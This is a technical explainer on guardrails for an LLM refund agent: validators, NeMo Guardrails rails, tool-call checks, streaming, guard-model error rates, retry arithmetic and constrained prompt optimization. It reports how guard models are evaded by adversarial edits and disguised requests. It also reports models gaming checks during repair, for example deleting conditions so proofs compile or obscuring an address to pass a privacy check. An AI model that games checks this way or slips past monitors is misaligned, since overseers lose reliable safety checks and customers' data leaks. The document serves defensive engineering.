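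For the refund agent, the action depends on the field. Suppose a customer paid $40.00, but the agent's reply has an amount of 400.00 and a message promising $400. A validator for Rule B looks up the order and reports a failure.

- With fix, the amount becomes 40.00, but the message still promises $400.
- With filter, the amount disappears, and the reply now breaks Rule A.
- With noop, the retailer loses $360 and has a log entry about it.
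- With exception, no money moves until the application decides what to do, which might be to reask or to pass the case to a person.

Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* generally recommends raising exceptions in complex applications, because the application can then respond according to which validators failed. For example, it might generate a new message if the tone check fails, but refer the case to a person if the check on the amount fails.

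Learned validators also need somewhere to run. Guardrails AI used to host the models for some of its validators, but it scheduled those servers to shut down on August 6, 2026, and told developers to run the models themselves or provide their own servers. If developers missed the notice, their application would either let outputs through unchecked or block them, depending on whether it failed open or closed.

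### NeMo Guardrails and the Colang language

NeMo Guardrails, which comes from the chip company NVIDIA, can manage a whole conversation as well as check the output. Developers write its rules in Colang, a language that mixes English phrases with syntax similar to Python's. A rule for the refund agent could look like this:

```
define user ask for refund
  "I want my money back"
  "Can I return these headphones?"

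define flow refund request
  user ask for refund
  $eligible = execute check_eligibility
  if not $eligible
    bot explain refusal
    stop
```

The phrase "ask for refund" is a canonical form, a short standard description of what a message means. The two quoted sentences are examples of it. The second block is a dialogue flow, which sets out what should happen after a message with that meaning. Here the software runs check_eligibility, a Python function the developer writes, and refuses the request if the order is not eligible.

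NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* divides the handling of a message into three stages:

1. The software finds the five example sentences most similar to the customer's message and puts them in a prompt. A language model then writes the canonical form.
2. If a flow covers that form, the Colang interpreter takes the next step from the flow, without a model. If not, a language model predicts the next step, with the five most relevant flows in its prompt as examples.
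3. A language model writes the bot's message, unless the developer has supplied fixed text for it.

The interpreter follows a flow exactly, but whether the flow starts depends on how a language model reads the customer's message. Someone who writes "The headphones broke after a day, please make this right" might get the canonical form "complain about product", in which case neither the refund flow nor its eligibility check would run. Rebedea and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo produced so many variants of the canonical forms that they recommend matching by similarity rather than exactly. The retailer should therefore check eligibility at the step that issues the payment, which every refund has to pass through, instead of relying on a flow to enforce it.

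NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* divides NeMo Guardrails' checks, called rails, into five types by where they run. Input rails check the user's message, and retrieval rails check documents the application looks up. Dialogue rails are the flows described above. Execution rails check tool use, and output rails check the response. Input and output rails often need their own language model, as the tutorial's self-checks do.

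In 2023, Rebedea and colleagues reported that the three-stage process costs about three times as much as a single call and takes about three times as long. The tutorial bot does not run all three stages, but in the example about proprietary information its two self-checks took 0.75 seconds, compared with 0.67 seconds for writing the response.

An output rail normally has an action that judges a message and a flow that responds to the verdict. Small mistakes in how they fit together can turn the rail off or make it fail open. The output check that Rebedea and colleagues published in 2023 prompted a model to judge whether a message was legal, ethical and harmless, then approved the message unless the model's answer contained the letters "no". An empty or garbled answer therefore counted as approval, while "Yes, nothing harmful" counted as a rejection. The action returned True for an acceptable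 message, but the description beside the code defined True as a violation.

NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* describes a newer format that avoids this confusion. Actions now return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the text. "Transform" means replacing the text, for example with a version without the private details. In a custom flow, the developer still has to write the line that acts on the decision, because a "block" decision has no effect without it.

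NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 list several other places where the software could treat a failed check as a successful one. It could treat a message as safe when it could not read a safety model's output. A feature that lets an application check messages without generating any could return a pass when the requested checks were unable to run. Both cases now produce an error. The release also added a connection to an outside safety service, and lets developers choose whether to allow or block messages when that service fails.

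Rebedea and colleagues advise against relying on the toolkit alone, particularly for safety. They see it as an addition to a model's existing safety training.

### Checking tool calls before they run

Many agents act through tool calls, so a validator that checks only the reply to the customer may act too late. If the refund agent has already called a payment tool, rejecting its message does not reverse the payment.

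NeMo Guardrails can check tool calls with IORails, a newer engine that NVIDIA still describes as experimental. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* explains that the model returns a request with the tool's name and inputs, and the application then runs the tool. Before the tool runs, IORails checks that the developer has declared it and that the inputs match the tool's JSON Schema. The check is ordinary code with no model calls, and it fails closed, so a malformed request or an invalid schema stops the call.

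This can enforce part of Rule B. The application can declare its tools for each request, so it could look up the order first and then declare a refund tool with a maximum of 40.00 and one permitted order number. Anthropic's service removes such a maximum before it builds a mask, but an ordinary schema validator can check the finished call against it.

A response that consists only of tool calls skips the output rails that check text, so if the agent emails customers through a tool, Rule C's check never runs on the email. A misspelled name in the configuration makes the software fall back to its default engine, which has no tool-call check of this kind, and the only sign is a warning in the log. Developers can set `require_iorails` to raise an error instead.

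Tool results also need checking, but input rails on the default engine do not check them, according to NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library*. In its example, a customer database returns the text "BOMB ME" as a client's ID, and the bot repeats it to the user unless an output rail is on. IORails checks the structure of tool results, confirming that each one answers an earlier call, but does not examine their content.

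### Streaming shows text before the check

Chat products often stream their answers, so the user sees the text as the model writes it. A validator that needs the whole answer would make the user wait. Checking the answer in pieces would shorten the wait, but some unchecked text may reach the user.

NeMo Guardrails does not stream checked output unless the developer turns this on. Once it is on, NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives these defaults:

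| Setting | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `chunk_size` | 200 | New tokens in each check |
| `context_size` | 50 | Tokens from the previous chunk that the next check sees again |
| `stream_first` | True | The user receives each chunk before the check runs on it |

With `stream_first` on, a failed check ends the stream with an error message, but the user already has the text that failed. The refund agent's messages are a sentence or two, far below 200 tokens, so a customer would receive the entire message, including anybody's address in it, before the first check began. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* leaves the application to handle text that it should not have shown. A web page could delete the message, but the customer may have already read it or taken a screenshot.

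Setting `stream_first` to False holds back each chunk until it passes, which delays the output. This protects against violations that fit inside one check, but it can miss those that span several. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400. If a customer's name is at token 140 and their address is at token 230, no check includes both, and the name has already been released by the time the address appears. Larger chunks make this less likely but lengthen the delay.

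Repairs are also harder to make in streamed output. NeMo Guardrails does not apply transformed text to a stream, so a rail that normally removes private details would have to block the text to have any effect. By default, Guardrails AI's validators run once about a sentence of text has accumulated. One table in the Guardrails AI documentation lists only noop and exception as actions that work with streaming, but the notes for version 0.6 also mention support for fixes. Guardrails AI's *Handling Fix Results for Streaming in Guardrails* explains how those fixes work. A developer who depends on a fix in a stream should test it.

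OpenAI's own toolkit does the opposite and, by default, shows the user no output until every check has finished. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* labels streaming "Fast but Less Safe". NVIDIA recommends streaming where delays matter, such as for customer support agents. I see little to gain from streaming for the refund agent, since waiting for two sentences takes perhaps a second.

Tool calls are better protected than text. IORails streams text as it arrives but holds back tool calls until the response is complete and they have passed its checks. If an agent writes to the customer and calls the payment tool in the same response, the customer could read "I have refunded $400" just before the software blocks the refund. It would be better for the agent to write that message after the payment tool has confirmed the amount.

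### Models that hide their token probabilities

Validators are the natural choice when a provider does not let developers see or change token probabilities. In *Text2Model*, Kadıoğlu, Uppuluri and Singirikonda (2026) wanted language models to translate ordinary descriptions into MiniZinc, a language for describing scheduling and other optimization problems to a solver. They considered grammar-constrained decoding, but closed models such as GPT restrict access to token probabilities, and the open models they could have constrained were weak at writing MiniZinc. So they let GPT-5.2 write the whole program and checked its grammar afterwards.

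Their check is another call to the language model, not a parser. The prompt contains MiniZinc's grammar rules and an instruction to correct errors. The table shows the results on 1,318 problems.

| Method | Model calls | Programs that ran | Programs with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then write the program | 1 | 1,163 | 913 |
| Add a check against the problem description | 2 | 1,246 | 927 |
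| Add a grammar check | 2 | 1,271 | 956 |

The grammar check added 108 programs that ran, but only 43 that gave the right answer. Much of the gain may come from having the model review its output, because a check without grammar rules added 83 programs that ran. Another 47 programs still failed, but some of these may have been grammatical with other faults, so the figures don't show how many grammar errors the check missed.

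A mask or an exact validator would have ruled out grammar errors in every finished program. MiniZinc's compiler is already an exact validator, since it rejects any program with a syntax error. Kadıoğlu and colleagues describe a feedback loop that returns these errors to the model. An application that released only programs the compiler accepted would guarantee valid syntax with any model, open or closed, but it could not guarantee that the model would ever produce such a program.

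### Rules A, B and C under a validator

A validator gives a hard guarantee if its check is exact, the check covers all the output the rule applies to, and a failure blocks release before the application shows any of the output or acts on it. In the notation used for masks, L is the set of outputs that obey the rule. If the check passes only outputs in L, and the application releases only outputs that pass, every released output is in L.

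To guarantee a rule, the check must never pass a bad output, but it may reject good ones. A check that rejects every refund over $30 would guarantee Rule B for any order of $30 or more, but it would also block correct refunds for many customers who were owed $40. A high false alarm rate hurts the business but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Rule A easily meets the conditions. The application waits for the whole reply, parses it and runs a schema validator that supports every keyword in the schema. Unlike a mask, this also catches a reply cut off by the length limit. A reply may contain the same field twice, such as an amount of 40 followed by an amount of 400. JSON parsers differ in which value they keep, so the validator could approve the 40 and the payment software could pay the 400. The application can avoid this by passing on the parsed object it checked instead of the original text.

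The validator checks Rule B against the order database. This check runs later than a mask built from the same lookup, so its data is fresher, but another process could still refund the order between the check and the payment. The retailer can prevent this by making the check and the payment a single database transaction, which either happens as a whole or not at all. The check should also subtract any earlier refunds on the order, or two refunds of $40.00 would each pass. If the database is unreachable, the payment has to wait.

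Even then, the guarantee covers only the amount field, not the message. A reply can refund $40.00 and promise the customer another $360 next week. If the retailer wants Rule B to cover promises, it could have code write every sentence about money from the checked amount and reject any other message text that contains a digit or a currency sign. That would still miss amounts written in words, such as "four hundred dollars".

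An exact check can enforce only part of Rule C. The application can search each message for other customers' email addresses, phone numbers and order numbers, and block any message that contains one. If the list of these strings is complete, this guarantees that no released message contains any of them in the form stored in the database.

A detector for personal data can find names and email addresses, but it doesn't identify whose they are. Guardrails AI's detector, when used with the fix action, replaces them with placeholders, so it would remove a customer's own name from the greeting of a message to that customer. The validator needs the customer's record to allow those details through and check the rest.

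The retailer needs a classifier or a judge to detect abuse and paraphrased disclosures. The application can run it on every complete message and block any message that it flags or returns no result for. This meets two of the conditions, but the check is not exact.

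## How often validators miss, and what retries do to the risk

A learned check, such as the one Rule C needs, makes two kinds of mistake. Its miss rate is the share of bad outputs it passes, and its false alarm rate is the share of good outputs it rejects. Judging a validator requires both figures, since one that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero.

### The 2023 figures for NeMo Guardrails

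When Rebedea and colleagues introduced NeMo Guardrails, they tried its moderation checks on 100 harmful and 100 helpful requests, using two OpenAI models.

| Set-up | Harmful requests blocked | Helpful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with input and output checks | nearly 99% | 2% |
| text-davinci-003 alone | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 with the input check | 87% | 3% |
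| text-davinci-003 with both checks | 97% | 5% |

The 99% figure includes requests that the model itself refused, so it is not the detection rate of the checks. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused all but seven of the harmful requests on its own, and the checks stopped about six of those seven. The results for text-davinci-003, an older model, are more informative because it let 76 harmful requests through on its own. With both checks, three got through.

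The toolkit's fact-checking was weaker. Rebedea and colleagues took answers supported by a source text, had a model rewrite them into similar but unsupported answers, and tested the check on equal numbers of each. It was right 80% of the time, so its miss and false alarm rates averaged 20%. Their advice not to rely on the toolkit alone for safety fits these results, since the best moderation score came from adding checks to a model that already refused most harmful requests.

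### Guard models on familiar and unfamiliar text

Several companies and research groups have since trained models to classify harmful text, usually called guard models or safety judges. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four of these models on 100 model responses, half of them harmful. They had another model rewrite the responses as stories and ran the judges again. People labelled the stories without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals every time, so the rewriting had changed the style but not the harm.

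| Judge | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Miss rate on stories | False alarm rate on stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 2% | 18% |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 22% | 36% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 70% | 4% |

With 50 responses of each kind, one response changes a rate by two percentage points, so the small differences mean little. But a rise from 12% to 36% is large, and it happened without anyone trying to fool the judge.

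The responses came from a public test set, and Eiras and colleagues suspect that some of the judges had trained on it or on similar data. Later results for the same models add to the suspicion. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 5,000 responses in English and Chinese. It reports F1-scores, which combine the share of bad outputs a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100. WildGuard scored 93 in the 2025 test and 70 on TRACE, and Llama Guard 3 fell from 92 to 66, though TRACE may simply be a harder test.

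The best-balanced model on TRACE, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.6% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 14.8% of safe ones. Three large language models voted on most of the labels, so some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on public test prompts and new ones. The models judged users' requests, not model outputs. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Every other model also did worse on the new prompts, although IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

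The size of the drop is uncertain. The margin of error on the new prompts is 8.2 points, and Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed. One printed example of a prompt that a guard should refuse is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many companies would want their assistant to answer. Young also acknowledges that the study cannot separate memorised test data from a real difference in difficulty.

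Two of Young's guard models sometimes answered the request instead of classifying it, one of them in 13.6% of its responses. A fail-closed application would count such an answer as a failed check. A developer who runs the guard model could also mask its output to allow only "safe" or "unsafe", but the verdict could still be wrong.

A validator built for one kind of text can do much better on that text than a general model. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a miss rate of 1.6% and a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 607 unseen examples from its own domain. A general model without training for the task missed 15.5% and raised false alarms on 35.7%. These are the developers' own figures, and the 0.4% is one false alarm in 238, so the true rate could be about 2%. The result is still a reason for the retailer to train or tune a Rule C check on its own messages.

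### Hostile inputs

Some people will try to get harmful messages past a validator. Eiras and colleagues simulated this by editing responses to mislead the judges while keeping the harmful content. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the unedited responses, missed every harmful response under two of the three kinds of edit. Llama Guard 3 missed 28% in its worst case. In the TRACE tests, one way of disguising requests cut YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1-score on responses from 86 to 35.

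*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges' verdicts with more than 6,400 human labels on responses to several kinds of attack. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. This result may not hold for judges in general, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that judges find easy. On difficult cases, a second opinion may add little. When the other judges were all wrong about a response, the remaining one was right as little as 17% of the time.

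### A thousand messages

Suppose the refund agent writes 1,000 messages, 10 of which break Rule C, and the retailer's validator has the same error rates as YuFeng-XGuard-8B on TRACE. The validator would catch about nine of the bad messages and miss one. It would also flag about 146 of the 990 good ones, so 94% of the 155 messages it holds back would be fine.

If the retailer sends all of these cases to human staff, it hands over 15.5% of its traffic, exceeding the 10% that Rule D allows. Having the agent try again is cheaper, and most of the rejected messages were harmless. But each retry may produce a real violation that the validator misses.

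### The arithmetic of retries

Let v be the violation rate, the share of the agent's outputs that break the rule before any check. Let m be the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. A single attempt releases a bad output with probability vm and a good one with probability (1 − v)(1 − f). Adding the two gives s, the probability that an attempt passes. If the application allows up to N attempts and releases the first output that passes, the probability that it releases a bad one is

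B(N) = (vm / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the equivalent formula for correct answers. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the risk approaches vm / s.

The table uses a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 2%. The violation rate might be 90% when a customer has manipulated the agent, and 10% when the prompt is badly written.

| Violation rate | Attempts allowed | Bad output released | Good output released | Nothing released |
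|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 4.5% | 9.8% | 85.7% |
| 90% | 3 | 11.7% | 25.4% | 62.9% |
| 90% | no limit | 31.5% | 68.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.5% | 88.2% | 11.3% |
| 10% | 3 | 0.6% | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | no limit | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0% |

If 90% of outputs are violations and the validator catches 95% of them, retrying until an output passes releases a bad one in about 31% of cases. The validator is no less accurate on later attempts. Of every 100 first attempts, 14.3 pass and 4.5 of those are bad, which is also about 31%. Retries keep that proportion but release outputs in more cases that would otherwise have ended with no reply.

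With a violation rate of 10%, the same policy raises the risk only from 0.5% to about 0.6%, and almost every customer gets a good reply. Without retries, false alarms can make a validator worse than having no validator. In Iyengar's data on a software-engineering agent, a single attempt fixed 32.5% of the issues, but only 25.1% still had a correct fix after a validator filtered the attempts, because it rejected some good ones.

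The formula can also help in deciding where to spend effort. In the 90% case with unlimited retries, halving the miss rate lowers the risk from 31% to 19%, while halving the violation rate lowers it to 4%, because the agent then also produces many more good outputs for the validator to pass.

Whether retrying is worthwhile depends on how much a bad output costs compared with what a good one is worth. In the 90% case, each attempt is 2.2 times as likely to release a good output as a bad one, so if a leaked address costs the retailer more than 2.2 times what a good reply is worth, every attempt loses money on average, including the first. In the 10% case, the threshold is about 176 times.

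Limiting attempts caps the risk, as long as the application fails closed when they run out. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) describes a medical-records system that allows up to three repair attempts and proposes human review for any record that still fails. But customers can still send the same request again. If every reply to a request would break Rule C and the validator misses 5% of those replies, a customer who sends it 14 times has about an even chance of receiving at least one bad reply. The retailer therefore needs to count rejections per customer as well as per message.

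### Errors that repeat

The table assumes that every case has the same violation rate and that the validator's errors are independent across attempts. Neither assumption is realistic. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems.

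Suppose that 10% of the refund agent's cases always lead to a violation and the other 90% never do. The average violation rate is still 10%, and one attempt still releases a bad output 0.5% of the time, but three attempts raise that to 1.4%. Retrying until an output passes raises it to 10%, compared with 0.6% in the table, because the agent retries each difficult case until the validator misses a violation.

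*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this pattern in programming tasks. The validator was a short set of tests, and a much longer set showed which of the accepted programs were correct. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to harder tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. When the harm was high enough, it was best not to try at all.

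Retries can add almost no risk when the validator repeats the same errors on every attempt. Suppose the violation rate is again 90%, and the validator misses every violation in 5% of cases and none in the rest. One attempt still releases a bad output 4.5% of the time, but unlimited retries leave that figure almost unchanged instead of raising it to 31%, as they would if misses were independent. In the other 95% of cases, the agent keeps trying until it produces a good reply. The risk stays this low only if cases arrive at random, because someone who discovers a case that the validator always misses can use it every time.

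Extra judges also help less when they make the same mistakes. If two judges each missed 5% of violations independently, only 0.25% would get past both. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems passed at least six of eight judges. On those problems, using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter. A developer can only find out whether extra verdicts help by testing the judges together on labelled cases.

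The miss rate also depends on the model that writes the outputs. Iyengar found that 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, passed a standard set of tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o, whose mistakes were evidently harder to detect. GPT-4o makes fewer mistakes, so its accepted programs can still be more reliable. But a retailer that upgrades its agent cannot assume that the miss rate will stay the same.

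### Whether a reask fixes the fault

In the calculations so far, each retry is a fresh attempt at the same prompt. But a reask includes an error message, and its content can make a large difference. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) compared four kinds of feedback in an experiment where a model answered questions about what a machine must do under a set of written requirements. An SMT solver, the kind of program Agent-C uses to test its rules, checked the answers.

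| Feedback after a rejected answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A message that the answer was wrong | 58.5% |
| The requirements that the answer violated | 80.0% |
| Those requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

A counterexample is a specific situation in which the answer breaks a requirement. First answers were similarly accurate in all four groups (46% to 54%), so the difference came from the repairs. The percentages are all multiples of 1/65, which suggests the test had only about 65 questions, but the gap between the first and last rows is too wide to be due to chance.

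For the refund agent, "invalid amount" would be a weak message. A better one would state that the customer paid $40.00 for order W48213 but the reply refunds $400.00. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) recommends reporting where a failure occurred, what the validator found and what it expected. Ordinary prose with those details worked nearly as well as labelled JSON fields.

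Adding detail to feedback does not always help. *FOL-Proof* (2026) gave a model up to three attempts to repair each of 500 translations of ordinary sentences into formal logic that a checker had rejected. The model produced an acceptable translation in 4.8% of cases when it started again without feedback, 22.8% when it received a short diagnosis, and 62.6% when it also saw readings that the checker would permit. Adding counterexamples brought no further gain.

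The jump to 62.6% is hard to interpret because the model could copy an answer that was certain to pass. The software chose the permitted readings closest to the model's rejected draft, and the closest reading may not be the one the sentence's writer intended.

A model can also pass a check by removing the content that fails it. *Sage* (2026) studies translating mathematical statements into Lean, a proof language whose compiler checks that each statement is well formed. When models received only the compiler's errors as feedback, they often made a statement compile by deleting its conditions or making them trivial. For example, a model might drop the word "positive" from a claim about positive numbers, which changes the claim. *Sage* adds a second model that scores whether the meaning is preserved, and its instructions rank a faithful draft that does not compile above a wrong one that does.

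Rule C can lead to the same kind of repair. If a validator reports that a message contains another customer's address, the agent may remove the house number and leave a description that identifies the house. The new message is less likely to trigger the check, but it still discloses the address.

A reask can therefore lower the violation rate while raising the miss rate. In a hypothetical example, 90% of first drafts break the rule and the validator misses 5% of those. After feedback, 30% of the new drafts break it, but the validator misses 30% of those because the remaining violations are subtler. The chance that an attempt releases a bad output doubles, from 4.5% to 9%. The repair experiments above did not measure this effect, but the retailer could do so by having people label a sample of repaired messages separately from first drafts.

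Feedback cannot help a model fix a fault that the validator does not detect. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* makes this point about programs that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones. The loop stops once a program passes the visible tests, so the model never receives an error message about the hidden fault.

### Theoretical limits on filtering by meaning

Better training data could lower many of these error rates, but some researchers argue that no amount of training could produce a perfect filter. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) bases one such argument on Rice's theorem, which establishes that almost any question about what a program does when it runs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Language models can write programs and instructions that work like programs, so a filter that had to judge what all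 such outputs would do would face an undecidable problem.

They also argue that individually acceptable outputs can combine into something unacceptable, which a filter that checks them one at a time may miss. They conclude that developers should treat harmful output as a security problem and limit what a system can reach or do, instead of relying on a classifier to recognise every bad text.

The undecidability argument has two limits. First, it concerns an unlimited set of programs, while a real model's outputs have a maximum length. There are finitely many such outputs, so a complete list of correct verdicts exists in principle, though nobody could compile it. Second, and more usefully, the theorem rules out a filter that makes no errors of either kind, but a filter can still have a miss rate of zero if it rejects everything it cannot verify. Type checkers for programming languages work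 this way, and programmers accept that these checkers reject some programs that would have run correctly.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) assumes that certain cryptographic problems are hard, as most computer security already does. Under that assumption, it shows that for some models, no efficient filter can distinguish some harmful prompts from harmless ones. The argument relies on the filter having less computing power than the model it protects, which is normal because developers want checks to use little computation. A second result describes a setting in which filtering outputs is also intractable. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that judgement about harm has to be part of the model itself.

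Rejecting everything doubtful works less well here, because the filter can't distinguish the harmful prompts from ordinary ones and would have to block both. But the theorem shows only that such models and prompts can exist, not that they are common. A developer could also give the filter as much computing power as the model, which would make it more expensive to run, or restrict the prompts and outputs so that nothing can be hidden in them.

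Neither argument explains the error rates measured so far. The judges in the 2025 test missed between 2% and 50% of harmful responses that people could recognise by reading. Those failures come from training and unfamiliar text, and developers can reduce them. The theorems matter for stronger claims, such as the claim that a filter will stop every attack. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, noted that existing guardrails seldom offered provable guarantees and called for certified bounds, which hold for every change to an input within a stated limit. Such a bound would cover small edits to a known message, but not a new way of disclosing an address.

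The retailer can avoid the problem by giving up free text. The agent could choose from 20 approved messages, and ordinary code could insert the customer's own name and the amount. A program could then check every message exactly, but the agent could not explain anything the 20 messages leave out.

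## How constraints steer prompt search

A better system prompt can lower the refund agent's violation rate and keep handovers to staff within Rule D's 10% limit without turning away customers who need a person. Prompt optimizers rewrite prompts automatically, and a developer can build rules into the search.

### The search loop

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimizer that is now part of DSPy, a framework for building programs out of language-model calls. GEPA starts with one simple prompt and a set of scored tasks, which it splits into feedback tasks and validation tasks. Then it repeats these steps:

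1. It picks a prompt from its pool and runs the system on a small batch of feedback tasks.
2. A scoring function gives each run a number and, where possible, an explanation, such as an error message.
3. A language model receives the prompt, the record of the runs and the explanations, and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch. If the average score improves, the prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on all the validation tasks.

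If the agent refunds an order that is 45 days old, the explanation of the mistake might mention the 30-day return period, and GEPA's next prompt might tell the agent to check the date first. When the budget of runs is used up, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation tasks.

Across six tasks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, reached 48.9. It used 24,000 runs per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. Reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38 to GEPA's 32.

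A search that always rewrites its best prompt tends to get stuck. GEPA therefore chooses among all the prompts that are best on at least one validation task, after removing those that another prompt beats overall. In a comparison on four tasks, this averaged 61.3, against 54.9 for always choosing the best prompt. GEPA compares prompts across tasks, not across rules, and still maximizes a single score.

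The loop improves whatever that score measures. Agrawal and colleagues once ran such a loop in reverse, searching for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics but still contained everything needed to solve the problems. The search inserted facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the instructions, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. If the refund agent's score counts only correct decisions, nothing in the loop limits how many cases the agent hands over.

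### Fixed penalties

The simplest way to add a rule is to subtract a penalty from the score. Suppose the retailer allows handovers in 10% of cases and breaches of Rule C (no abuse, no other customer's data) in 2% of messages. The search has produced three prompts, with these invented results:

| Prompt | Correct decisions | Handovers | Breaches of Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 1% |
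| 2 | 78% | 6% | 4% |
| 3 | 72% | 9% | 2% |

Only prompt 3 is feasible, meaning that it meets both limits. The developer chooses a weight for each rule, multiplies it by the measured rate and subtracts the result from the percentage of correct decisions:

| Weight on handovers | Weight on breaches | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 59 | 68 | 61 |
| 1 | 5 | 55 | 52 | 53 |
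| 2 | 10 | 30 | 26 | 34 |

With equal weights, the search picks prompt 2, which leaks too much. Raising the weight on breaches to 5 makes it pick prompt 1, which hands over twice as many cases as Rule D allows. Weights of 2 and 10 give the right answer, but the developer could only have known that after seeing these three prompts, and the next rewrite may need different weights.

Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025) use a fixed penalty on prompt length in *Cost-Aware Prompt Optimization*. They also call their method CAPO, but it is unrelated to the Microsoft method of that name. Their score is

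f_γ(p) = f(p) − γ × (relative length of p)

where f is accuracy, γ is a weight chosen in advance, and the relative length compares the prompt with the longest one at the start. They also ran the search with γ set to zero. On school mathematics, the penalty shortened the best prompts from 128 tokens to 110 on average and lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 73.7%. On sorting news stories by topic, the best prompts were longer with the penalty (481 tokens) than without it (297). The penalty did shorten the average prompt in the pool as the search went on, but it put no limit on the one that won.

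*Survival of the Safest* (Sinha, Cui and colleagues, 2024) scores each prompt by a weighted sum of its task and security scores. On a spelling task, putting all the weight on the task score gave 71% on the task and 44% on security. Putting all the weight on security, or weighting the two equally, gave 61% and 93%. (The paper's text describes the weights the other way round, but the numbers fit only this reading.) A developer who needed 90% security would have preferred another prompt in the pool, which scored 64% on the task and 90% on security.

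### Pareto sets

Searching for a Pareto set avoids choosing weights in advance. One prompt dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and the Pareto set contains every prompt that no other dominates. *MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) extends the length-penalty method to search for such a set. It returns prompts with different trade-offs between accuracy and running cost, and the developer then picks one. The method did better than an older Pareto method in 8 of 12 combinations of model and task.

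All three refund prompts belong to the Pareto set, so a developer could pick prompt 3. But if the search had found only prompts 1 and 2, both would still be in the set, even though both break a rule. A longer search might add a prompt to the set that decides 85% of cases correctly and hands over 25%, but that prompt wouldn't help.

Nothing steers the search toward the region the retailer cares about, because the limits don't affect how prompts are ranked. Lowering the handover limit from 10% to 5% would not change which prompts dominate which. It also wouldn't change their order under fixed weights, because subtracting the limit from every prompt's handover rate shifts all the scores by the same amount.

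*Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) therefore treats finding the Pareto set and finding the best feasible prompt as separate problems. It describes the Pareto set as the most general target when there are no explicit constraints. The retailer has explicit constraints, so it needs the best feasible prompt.

### Filters

A search can also discard every candidate that breaks a rule, and some of these filters need only the text of the prompt. The optimizer in *Mi-Memory* (2026), a memory system for personal assistants, rejects a rewritten prompt before running it if the rewrite has removed a required safety clause, citation clause or JSON marker. This check takes almost no compute and prevents the search from deleting a rule to gain accuracy, but it does not test whether the model obeys the clause.

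Other filters test behaviour and can be too strict to be useful. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) tried a filter that rejected any prompt with a net loss of compliance on any requirement, compared with the original prompt. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-document questions, all 21 optimized prompts failed, so each of the nine runs returned its original prompt. On SQuAD 2.0, another question set, an optimized prompt survived in five of nine runs. The average share of exact answers was 50% to 61% with the filter and 72% to 78% without it.

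Some of the rejections were due to chance. The validation sets had 150 to 200 items, and one changed answer could get a candidate rejected. In three runs, the software ran the original prompt again and it failed the comparison with its own earlier result. Rule D would also reject some prompts by chance. A prompt that hands over 8% of cases on average would exceed 10% in about one in five tests of 40 cases.

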